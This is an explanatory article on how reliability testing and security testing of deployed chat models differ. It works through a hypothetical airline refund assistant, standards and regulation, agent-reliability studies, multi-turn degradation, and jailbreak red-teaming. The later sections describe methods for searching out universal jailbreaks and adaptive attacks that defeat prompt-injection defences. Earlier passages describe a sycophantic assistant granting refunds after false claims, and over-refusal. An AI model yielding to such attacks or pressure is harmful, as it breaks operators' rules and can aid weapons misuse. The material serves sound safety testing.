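# How reliability testing and security testing of deployed language models relate

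## What quality, reliability, security and misuse-resistance mean for a chat model

Reliability testing of a chat model measures how often the model does its job when ordinary people use it. Security testing measures whether someone who wants the model to fail can make it fail, and how much time, money or skill that takes. Both kinds of test apply to the same product, typically a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to produce more of it) that a company offers to customers. The results can differ sharply, because an assistant may serve thousands of honest customers without trouble and still fail the first time someone tries to trick it.

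Before language models existed, reliability engineering had developed around machines such as aircraft and reactors, and computer security around protecting secrets from intruders. Their vocabularies overlap, and neither fits a chat model very well, so many disagreements about what a test has shown are about what the terms mean.

### What is under test

A customer talks to more than the trained model. The company that deploys the model, called the operator, adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation and that the customer normally does not see. The operator may also add filters, which are separate programs that screen messages or replies, and it chooses settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Some operators also connect tools so that the model can look up a booking or issue a refund. Test results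 describe this whole system as it was configured when tested, so even a one-line change to the system prompt makes them out of date.

A language model builds its reply piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a probability distribution over possible continuations, so the same question can get different replies on different runs. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives this as one reason why quality models for conventional software do not fully fit AI. The variation also makes incidents harder to investigate. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May 2026 US government workshop on AI incidents discussed how hard it is to reproduce an incident when similar conditions can yield different outputs.

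A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the replies. The score depends on a grader, the person or model that labels each reply as acceptable or not. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, for example, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether AI agents (models that act through tools) had broken their constraints. A refusal is a reply that declines the request. It can be the right reply, but refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones is a mistake called over-refusal. A jailbreak is user input meant to get a model to produce what its safety rules forbid.

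A hypothetical airline's assistant answers questions about bookings and can issue refunds through a tool. Its system prompt strictly forbids refunding a ticket more than 24 hours after booking. If a customer who booked three days ago asks for a refund, the assistant should politely refuse and explain why.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out a common vocabulary for reliability and security. It defines a system's service as its behaviour as its users perceive it. The service is correct when it implements the system's function, and a failure occurs when the service stops doing so. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Faults can come from inside or outside the system. An outside fault does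 harm only if the system has a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that allows the outside fault to cause harm.

Suppose the customer with the three-day-old booking writes that the airline extended its refund window last week. This false claim is an external fault, and the model's tendency to defer to confident statements about policy is the vulnerability. Once the conversation proceeds as though the window were longer, the system is in error. If the airline then pays the refund, the service has failed. If the refund tool instead checks the booking time independently and blocks the payment, there has been a fault and an error but no failure, or only a smaller one if the assistant had already promised the refund.

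Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as "continuity of correct service". They treat security as a composite of confidentiality (nobody gets information without authorization), integrity (nobody alters the system without authorization) and availability (the service is ready for authorized actions).

The scheme depends on a specification, and a chat model's is very incomplete. A service can fail by breaching its specification or because the specification described the function badly, and Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable". Such disputes can be rare in ordinary software, but they come up constantly with a chat model. The airline wrote down the 24-hour rule, but not how long an answer about baggage should be or what to tell a customer who says that her father is dying and she needs the money back. The grader has to decide afterwards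 whether the reply was acceptable. Standards bodies have also made allowances for AI systems. ISO/IEC 25059, the international quality model for these systems, has a modified definition of functional correctness because, in the wording that arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* quotes, they "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances".

Harmful text fits the definition of security less well. Suppose a user gets the airline's assistant to write instructions for a serious crime. The service stays available, no confidential record leaks, and nobody alters the system or its data. Avižienis and colleagues give malicious faults three possible goals, which are to disrupt service, to reach confidential information and to modify the system improperly, and this user has none of them. Security does also require "availability for authorized actions only", so one could class writing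 the instructions as an unauthorized action by the system. But somebody would then have to list the authorized actions, which brings back the problem of the missing specification.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) dealt with the gap by adding misuse as a category in its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). In a NIST presentation, Vassilev lists four goals an attacker may have: breaking availability, violating integrity, compromising privacy, and misuse, which means deliberately getting round the restrictions that the owner of a generative AI system has put on its use. The OECD's summary of the taxonomy lists misuse violations among the extensions for generative AI, which suggests that the need for the category is recent.

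A chat model's security is how well the system meets its requirements when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Misuse-resistance is the part of security that concerns how well the model withholds harmful help from users who try to get it.

### Four failures of the airline assistant

- A customer who booked five hours ago asks whether she can have her money back. She can, and the assistant tells her so in the fourth paragraph of an essay on fare classes. The facts are right and the answer is unclear, which makes this a failure of quality: how good a reply is when the model works as intended, meaning correct, relevant, complete and clear.
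- The airline's testers put her question to the assistant ten times. Nine replies give the right answer and one tells her that she is too late. That is a failure of reliability: how dependably the model delivers acceptable replies across repeated runs, rewordings and ordinary faults in expected use.
- A customer whose booking is three days old insists that the rule has changed, repeats it twice, and gets the refund. This one counts against reliability and security at once.
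- A user with no interest in flying spends an evening trying to get harmful instructions out of the assistant, and succeeds. Misuse-resistance has failed.

Quality and reliability come apart because one good reply is poor evidence about the next. A benchmark score of 90 per cent could come from a model that always fails the same tenth of the questions, or from one that fails every question one time in ten. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone cannot separate the two cases. The airline would care, since it could route a known set of bad questions to its staff and could do nothing of the kind about a random tenth. (In ISO's vocabulary "quality" is the umbrella term and reliability is one part of it. The sense here is narrower.)

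The refund given after the customer insists belongs under two headings because she may or may not believe what she says. Perhaps she read about another airline's policy, or perhaps she knows that the window is 24 hours and insists anyway. The messages can be identical, so the model may be unable to tell from the text which customer it has. The cases differ in who chose the input and with what aim. Avižienis and colleagues similarly classify human-made faults by the objective of the person behind them. Under their scheme, the honest customer has made a mistake and the dishonest one has introduced a malicious fault.

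That difference determines how a tester chooses inputs. Reliability testing samples from an operational profile, the distribution of inputs the operator expects in real use. Security testing starts from a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have and how much effort they can put in. Suppose one conversation in five hundred contains a false claim about the refund window, and the assistant accepts every one. This weakness lowers the assistant's success rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.2 percentage points, but anyone who knows about it can get a refund every time.

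Insistence is a form of adversarial social pressure, as are false authority, flattery and gradual persuasion. People use these tactics to make a model drop a correct answer or a justified refusal. The tactics exploit sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user even when doing so is inaccurate or unwise. Honest customers also do these things without intending to manipulate the model, so social pressure is both a reliability and a security problem.

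### The dispute over attacks and reliability

Researchers disagree about whether the line belongs there. Rabanser and colleagues limit reliability to natural variation and incidental faults, leaving out attacks, and MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, treats safety in ordinary use and resistance to jailbreaks as independent. Kumar and Mishra (2025) take a wider view in *Robustness in Large Language Models*. They define robustness to cover everything from typing errors and paraphrases to adversarial manipulation, including jailbreaks, and they hold that a model prone to such manipulation "cannot be considered safe or reliable".

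International standards give the wider view some support, perhaps by accident. ISO/IEC (2023) note that the ISO/IEC 25059 quality model treats robustness as a sub-characteristic of reliability. If robustness is understood in Kumar and Mishra's sense, resistance to jailbreaks becomes part of reliability. But the standards define robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under varying conditions, and the dispute is over whether an attacker counts as a "condition".

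There is a good practical case for counting successful attacks as reliability failures. An airline cannot rely on an assistant that any customer can talk into a mistake, and the financial loss is much the same whether the customer was confused or dishonest. Ordinary failures and successful attacks may also share causes. Kumar and Mishra suggest that a model that has learned accidental patterns in its training data will do badly on unfamiliar inputs and might also be easier to attack through those patterns.

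The argument against combining reliability and security in a single figure is that the result would be hard to interpret. A reliability figure measures how often a system fails across an operational profile, which is the mix of requests expected in normal use. Attackers don't follow that distribution. They look for whatever fails, and when the airline fixes it, they look for another weakness. Averaging their successes with ordinary customers' experience gives a percentage that describes neither group. It can also hide a bad tradeoff, such as an assistant that prevents refund fraud by refusing every refund request, including legitimate ones.

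Even Rabanser and colleagues do not fully separate reliability from security. Their review of earlier work on robustness lists prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, alongside ordinary sensitivity to wording.

The 2004 taxonomy defines reliability as "continuity of correct service" without restricting the cause of an interruption, so under the literal definition an attack can reduce reliability. But Avižienis and colleagues also want every specification to state how frequent and how severe failures may be "for specified classes of faults and a given use environment". On that reading, a figure such as "99 per cent reliable" is incomplete without a list of the faults it covers. For testing, the narrow sense of reliability, which excludes attacks, is more workable because sampling ordinary traffic and searching for failures are different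 tasks. The taxonomy does not help with measurement, since Avižienis and colleagues saw no consensus in 2004 on measures of dependability and security and left the matter open.

### How NIST and the EU AI Act divide the ground

NIST's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) separates reliability from security in its chapter on trustworthy systems, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). The chapter puts accuracy and robustness under "valid and reliable", and defines reliability as correct operation under the conditions of expected use over a given period. It puts both attacks and misuse under "secure and resilient", where resilience extends to "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse)" of a model or its data. The categories overlap slightly because robustness also covers uses that nobody anticipated at the start, which might include a customer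 arguing with a chat model about a refund policy. NIST is now revising the framework, but the changes the White House told it to make in July 2025 don't affect this distinction.

Three years later, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), written by NIST staff for the May 2026 workshop, proposed two categories of incident. "AI under attack" covers adversarial compromise of confidentiality, integrity or availability, including by prompt injection. "Misuse or malfunction" covers harm without any such compromise, including criminal assistance, hallucination (the confident invention of facts) and sycophancy. This division moves misuse out of the security category and groups it with malfunction. That may suit incident responders, for whom a stolen model and a criminal customer are different emergencies. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering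 separate guidance for the two categories, and adds that a technically secure system can still do harm through wrong outputs or unsafe decisions.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding law, but it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and an airline's refund assistant would probably not be one. It requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems". Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Article 15 treats inputs designed to make a model err as a cybersecurity matter, whereas Kumar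 and Mishra treat them as a matter of robustness.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

If all three texts applied to the airline, its failures would sort roughly as follows. The entries are readings of the wording, not rulings.

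| Failure | NIST, 2023 | Raunak and Cihon, 2026 | EU AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer in ten runs | Valid and reliable | Malfunction | Paragraphs 1 and 4 |
| Refund after an honest mistake about the rule | Valid and reliable | Malfunction (sycophancy) | Paragraph 4 |
| Refund after a deliberate lie about the rule | Secure and resilient | Attack or malfunction | Paragraph 4 or 5 |
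| Harmful instructions for a determined user | Secure and resilient | Misuse | Unclear |

The "unclear" is there because the person who gets harmful instructions out of a chat model is often an ordinary user who is allowed to use it. That user is an "unauthorised third party" if the phrase means someone with no right to alter the system's outputs, but not if it means someone with no right to use the system, and the article does not settle which. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define any of the three terms in its title. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55, which deals with general-purpose AI models. Article 55 is probably more relevant to a company that trains a chat model, since it concerns the model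 itself, whatever products other firms build on it.

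## Testing reliability under expected use

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) hold in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim about an AI system's reliability needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the users, inputs and tools that the claim covers) and documented evidence. To gather evidence, a tester estimates the operational profile, samples tasks from it, runs each task several times, varies the wording and conditions, grades the replies, and reports the mean and spread of the results. Chat models complicate each of these steps.

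### The operational profile

To get the overall success rate, testers multiply each kind of request's share of the operational profile by its success rate and add up the results.

Suppose 70 per cent of the messages to the airline's assistant are simple booking questions, which it handles acceptably 98 per cent of the time. Another 25 per cent are refund requests (90 per cent acceptable), and the last 5 per cent are complicated complaints (60 per cent). Overall, the assistant handles 94.1 per cent of messages acceptably. Then a storm grounds the fleet, and the shares of the three message types become 40, 45 and 15 per cent. The overall rate drops to 88.7 per cent, so the failure rate nearly doubles even though the assistant hasn't changed.

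The airline can at least count its messages once the assistant is live. Rabanser and colleagues argue that AI agents in general have no fixed set of conditions to count, because an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed at design time, and because software, data and user behaviour keep changing. They therefore do not offer a classical failure rate. They call their metrics a "working operationalization" and point out that software reliability engineers also started by counting defects, before they had formal models.

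That argument is strong for a general-purpose agent and weaker for a refund assistant with a year of logs. A company that trains a general chat model is closer to the first situation. It often uses a benchmark in place of the profile, so the weights are whatever the benchmark's designers happened to choose. Public reports of AI failures can't supply the missing weights either, because, as Pan and colleagues note, hardly anyone records how much a system was used, so the reports give counts of failures but not rates.

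### Tasks and answer keys

Grading tasks drawn from the profile requires correct reference answers, which published benchmarks do not always have. For example, τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and an audit found errors in 24 of its 50 original airline tasks, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous specifications. Rabanser and colleagues removed those 24 tasks and compared results on the remaining 26 with results on all 50.

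Accuracy was much higher on the corrected tasks. The agents' stated confidence also matched their success more closely, since an agent that solves a task and says it is confident looks overconfident if a faulty answer key marks it wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent that gives the same right answer five times is consistent even if the key marks it wrong every time.

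### Repeated runs

Most agent benchmarks report one accuracy figure from one run of each task. Two measures use repeated runs instead. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k runs, and pass^k is the probability of success in all k. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a model succeeds on 90 per cent of runs, pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds, is 99.999999 per cent, and pass^8, the chance that all eight succeed, is about 43 per cent. Pass@8 suits a programmer who can check eight attempts and keep one that works. Pass^8 is more relevant to an airline, because eight customers with the same question each get one reply, and the chance that at least one reply is bad is about 57 per cent.

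The figure of 43 per cent holds only if the model has the same 90 per cent chance of solving every task. If it instead always solves the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth, pass^8 and pass@8 are both 90 per cent. With 90 per cent accuracy, pass^8 can therefore be anywhere between 43 and 90 per cent, and running each task once cannot narrow that range. Five runs of each task are much better than one, but a tester with only five must still assume that runs are independent to estimate pass^8.

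Repeated runs are necessary even with the temperature set to zero. Rabanser and colleagues used that setting wherever the model allowed it, and outcomes still varied. They attribute this kind of variation to computational details such as floating-point rounding and server load.

### Wording, conditions and grading

Unlike benchmark authors, customers abbreviate, leave out words, make spelling mistakes and put the important fact last. Tools time out and databases change their date formats. A tester can reproduce these conditions by rewording each task without changing its meaning and by making some tool calls fail on purpose. Deciding how much of this to add is difficult because the right amount again depends on the operational profile. A test in which every fifth tool call fails shows how an agent handles faults, but it does not measure the failure rate of an assistant whose tools fail once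 a week.

Grading is easiest when the task has a checkable end state. In τ-bench, the grading program compares the final database with the one that a correct agent would have left. An agent can still reach the right end state in an unacceptable way, for example by changing a booking without first verifying the customer's identity. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure. They also count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is unsupported and passes the case to a human. Under that second rule, an assistant that passed every case to a human could score very well, so the airline would need to count such referrals separately.

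The final report should give results for each kind of request, along with the variation between runs, because the overall average can hide a category that fails badly. It should also give the number of trials, since a model that sometimes fails can still pass every trial in a test.

### The Princeton study of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton put many of these steps into practice. They studied how aviation, nuclear power, car making and other safety-critical industries treat reliability, found four recurring dimensions of reliability, and defined twelve metrics for those dimensions.

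| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and use similar resources |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats and tool interfaces change, and when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and the Brier score, which combines the two |
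| Safety | The share of tasks with no rule violation (compliance), and how severe the violations are |

Each robustness metric is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80 to 68 per cent when the instructions are reworded scores 0.85. The Brier metric is one minus the average squared difference between confidence (from 0 to 1) and outcome (0 or 1).

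The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent would still have a high average score.

Outcome consistency has the formula

C = (1/T) Σ (2p − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks, p is the success rate on a given task, and the sum runs over all tasks. The variance of a pass/fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. The formula subtracts from 1 the ratio of the actual variance to that maximum. A task with p = 0.9 scores 0.8² = 0.64, and a coin flip scores 0. An agent that always fails a task scores 1 on it, the same as an agent that always succeeds, because the metric concerns repeatability and not skill. (An earlier preprint stated the calculation wrongly, so its figures may not be comparable.)

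The metric partly depends on accuracy, although the study presents its metrics as independent of it. At 90 per cent average accuracy the score cannot be lower than 0.64, while at 50 per cent it can be 0. The metric also gives scores that are too high when there are few runs. With five runs, a task on which the agent succeeds at random half the time gets 0.2 on average, since five results can never be split evenly.

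Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 corrected airline tasks and 165 from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each agent attempted each task five times. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users, with typing errors and abbreviations. In a separate condition, the researchers injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into tool calls with a 20 per cent probability. They also renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

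Accuracy rose steadily over roughly two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all 15 models. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but took them in varying order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

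Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats. Paraphrases caused more trouble, and sensitivity to them differed widely between models, although the newest ones were generally somewhat better. It is odd that an agent should recover from a server error and then stumble over "pls", but the server error arrives with a label saying that something has gone wrong, which a clumsy sentence does not. (That explanation is a guess. The study did not test it.)

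Calibration improved clearly in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models got worse. An agent that reports 70 per cent confidence in every answer and is right 70 per cent of the time has good calibration but poor discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

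Rabanser and colleagues describe a real case of misplaced confidence. Without expressing any doubt, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues believe that calibration tests would detect such failures, though they did not run any on that chatbot.

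Recent models also broke fewer rules on the airline tasks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, and severe violations were rare. The study excludes adversarial attacks, but the grader for these tasks had instructions to flag any agent that made unauthorized exceptions after emotional appeals or accepted false claims of authority. The compliance score therefore covers a little of what a security tester would look for, although nobody searched for the most effective appeals.

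#### Limits and an objection

Two benchmarks are a narrow sample, and Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. A language model graded the safety results, so its errors affect them. The choice of metrics and weights is partly subjective. The tests ran at a temperature of zero, which removes one source of variation, so an assistant running at a higher temperature may be less consistent than these results suggest.

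The study is also about agents, and its metrics for the order of actions mean little for a chat model that only answers questions. But its measures of outcome consistency, sensitivity to paraphrase and calibration apply easily to chat models, and its airline tasks are fairly close to ordinary chat because they are conversations with a simulated customer.

Models with the same imperfect accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are. A perfectly accurate model would also be reliable, because it would always be consistent and could be fully confident without ever being wrong. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but argue that current models are nowhere near perfect accuracy on realistic agent tasks. They expect that to continue because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

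The reply is convincing for hard tasks but less so for easy ones, since an operator does not have to make its customers' questions harder each year. At 99 per cent accuracy, outcome consistency is at least 0.96 and pass^8 at least 92 per cent, so the extra metrics have little room to vary. But an airline that handles 10,000 conversations a day would still have 100 failures daily, and it would want to know whether the same kinds of question caused them each day.

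Rabanser and colleagues also concede that consistency is not always desirable. Someone using a model to brainstorm, for example, wants different ideas each time. For such uses, they recommend dropping the consistency metric or changing its weight.

### Conversations over several turns

Benchmarks usually put the whole task in one message, but real users often start with a vague request and add details as they go. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting drop in performance in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until the boy is ready, then supplies the numbers in later messages. A language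 model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The simulated user never disputed a correct answer, so the experiment involves neither pushback nor an adversary.

Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each of three settings: the original message, the message split into pieces over several turns, and all the pieces listed in a single message. The models wrote code, database queries, calls to software tools, table captions, and summaries, and solved arithmetic problems. The tests comprised more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

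Every model did worse on every task when the instructions were spread over several turns, with an average drop of 39 per cent from the original setting. GPT-4.1's score, for example, fell from 93 to 46 on database queries and from 97 to 73 on code. Listing the pieces in one message preserved about 95 per cent of the original performance, which rules out lost information or awkward rewording as the main cause. Average losses were large regardless of model size, and the two reasoning models (which generate intermediate steps before they answer) did no better than the rest.

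Laban and colleagues split the loss into two parts, using the ten scores, from 0 to 100, that a model received on each instruction:

- aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" reports that when instructions were delivered over several turns instead of all at once, models' aptitude fell by 16 per cent on average and their unreliability rose by 112 per cent. The gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same multi-turn instruction was about 50 points. The paper concludes that the models could mostly still do the tasks, but much less dependably.

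That conclusion depends somewhat on how aptitude and unreliability are calculated. Four of the six tasks are pass/fail, and on these a model needs only two successes in ten runs for an aptitude of 100 and only two failures for an unreliability of 100. A model that went from ten successes to two would show no loss of aptitude. "Aptitude" here means that the model can occasionally do the task, which is closer to pass@k than to what most people would call ability. The drop in average performance does not have this problem, so it is the safer figure to quote.

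The scoring otherwise favoured the longer conversations. A model could make an attempt at every turn and received credit for its best one, but it had only one attempt in the single-message settings (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, conference version).

#### Why the models get lost

Laban and colleagues found that models tended to propose a full solution too early and fill the gaps with assumptions. They then relied on the faulty attempt when new details arrived. Long replies made this worse because they contained more assumptions. The models also gave too little weight to what users said in the middle of the conversation. Two turns were enough to produce the effect in the two models tested with different numbers of pieces.

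A translation test supports this account. When the user supplied a document two sentences at a time, performance hardly changed, because each new sentence left the earlier translation intact. By contrast, a new condition in a database query can change the whole query.

Lowering the temperature made answers more consistent for single messages but helped little in conversations. Reducing GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 0 cut its unreliability on complete instructions from 17.8 to 2.8 points. Over several turns, unreliability stayed near 30 points even when both GPT-4o and the simulated user ran at temperature 0. A difference of one word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. Repeating all earlier user messages at each turn recovered only some of the lost performance. Laban and colleagues recommend that users start a new chat and put everything in one message.

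They think their figures are probably too low, because the simulated users were cooperative and always supplied all the necessary information in the end. Real users change their minds or give up, but they also often give most of the details at the start, and the experiment does not measure how common each pattern is. The 39 per cent loss applies to one type of conversation, so to turn it into a failure rate for a deployed assistant, an operator would need to know from its own logs how many conversations are of that type.

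#### Results from newer models

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports an average drop of 33 per cent, though some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks. The improvement from 39 per cent may be smaller than it looks, because the old figure compared split conversations with the original instruction, while the new one compares them with the pieces listed in one message. On the new baseline, the 2025 averages imply a drop of roughly 36 per cent.

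Training can apparently close much of the gap. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reproduced a drop of at least 31 per cent and then trained models to handle split instructions, which recovered 75 to 100 per cent of the difference. The training also made the smallest model perform worse on single-message instructions. If the result holds for large commercial models, developers can train them not to get lost when instructions are split across messages.

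In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (September 2026), Handa and Azad extended the experiment to systems that look up documents before answering. They took 750 questions that require combining several facts, split each across several messages, and ran ten models with seven retrieval methods, five times per question. The score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, fell by 11.7 per cent on average when the search query included all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3 per cent when it included only the latest. These losses are much smaller than Laban's, but the tasks differ (short factual answers instead of code or summaries), so the smaller losses are weak evidence of progress between 2025 and 2026.

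Some of the loss came from searching with conversational wording, which found worse documents, but the split conversations still scored 11.6 points lower when the system retrieved all the supporting passages in both settings. Unreliability rose from 13.4 to 19.7 points, a 47 per cent increase, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points.

The strongest model in the comparison, OpenAI's 5.6 Luna, lost 5.4 points on average. Google's Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points, but its unreliability nearly doubled, so a customer who explained a problem to it bit by bit would get much less predictable answers than one who explained it all at once.

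## Testing misuse-resistance by searching for inputs that fail

Sampling from an operational profile does not work for testing misuse-resistance, because an attacker may type something that ordinary customers would almost never type. The security tester instead searches for inputs that make the model fail and records how hard the search was.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a large search of this kind by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. In July 2026, FAR.AI compared the flagship models of four companies: Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) and Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI).

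### The steps of a security test

The tester starts with the threat model, which must specify the attacker's access to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. An attacker may have the model itself and be able to inspect its internal calculations, may see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, or may see only the finished replies. The airline's customers see only the replies. So does FAR.AI's imagined attacker, who pays for ordinary API access, wants help with weapons or hacking, has a toolkit of known techniques and is careful with money. Results for this attacker do not carry over to others, such as the airline's most likely attacker, who has no toolkit, wants a refund and will give up after 15 minutes.

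FAR.AI then defined the forbidden outcomes by writing 360 attacker goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half state a harmful purpose openly. The other half are technical requests for information that has little legitimate use, so leaving out the motive doesn't make them innocent. Two outside specialists rated each technical goal. They agreed less on the chemical and explosive goals, because the same procedures often have industrial uses. As a check, the researchers also gave the models the goals without any jailbreak, and the models refused almost every chemical and explosive request.

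The tester then chooses attacks and a budget. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks, mostly from public sources, which combine in more than 100 million valid ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) assembled another 500. Trying all 1,500 on all 360 goals and four models would have taken over two million conversations, so they screened first. They tried each combination on eight goals per domain. Combinations that succeeded on at least four went on to 24 new goals, and those that succeeded on at least half of these went on to all 72 goals in the domain. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 (75 per cent). Screening loses few universal jailbreaks, since a combination that works three times in four passes the first round about 97 per cent of the time.

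Grading is harder here than in the airline's refund tests, where a program can compare databases. A language model scored every reply on how fully it complied, whether it addressed the goal, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A reply counted as a successful jailbreak only if it passed on all three. Team members also labelled 600 replies by hand. Compared with their labels, the automatic grader missed 23.6 per cent of jailbreaks overall and a third of those in biology, and it wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the replies that were not jailbreaks.

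Those misses could keep a universal jailbreak below the 75 per cent threshold. If the grader missed a third of successes evenly, a combination that worked on every biology goal would score about 67 per cent and would not count as universal. The real effect is probably smaller, because misses should be more common among borderline replies, and the test did find ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older Grok model. Timm and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted, but argue that the comparison between models still holds. Comparisons between domains are less safe. The hand-labelled sample also contained no genuine jailbreaks of a Claude or GPT model, so the grader's miss rate on those models is unknown. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate.

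Finally, the tester reports the result and defines the metric. "Attack success rate" can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals that an attacker eventually reaches, and the second can be far higher. FAR.AI's main figure is the number of universal jailbreaks found. The random search found 63 for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the search using the expert's much smaller pool found 385 and 231. Neither search found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

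For Grok, 6 per cent of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's. Both percentages are correct, but they depend on who chose the attacks as well as on the model.

### Fixed attack sets and attackers who adapt

FAR.AI chose its attacks in advance and did not change them in response to a model's replies. MLCommons likewise uses publicly known attacks in its jailbreak benchmark. With a fixed set, every model faces the same test, and a tester can repeat it next year to see whether a new version has improved.

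A fixed set of attacks becomes easier to pass as it ages, because companies see the attacks too and can block them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it learns of it. Timm and colleagues reworked the techniques they found online because they expected companies to have blocked exact copies. A developer can also train a model against the set, and a better score may then mean only that the model has learned to recognize those particular attacks.

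A real attacker who fails will try something else. Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally shown attack success rates near zero, and adapted their attacks to each one. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. They also ran a benchmark's fixed attacks against two of the prompt injection defences. Those attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. A defence can therefore stop nearly all of a fixed set of attacks and still give almost no protection against someone who persists.

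Results from adaptive attacks are harder to compare. Nasr and colleagues chose whichever attack seemed most promising for each defence and mostly kept the original benchmarks, and they warn against using their figures to rank the defences. A team with better ideas might have got different numbers. Nasr and colleagues also allowed themselves plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. That is the right test of a claim that a defence works, but an operator cannot use it to estimate how long breaking the defence would take.

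FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because running a new search against a live model for each goal would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The clean results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore evidence of resistance to known techniques, but little evidence of resistance to a skilled attacker with time to experiment.

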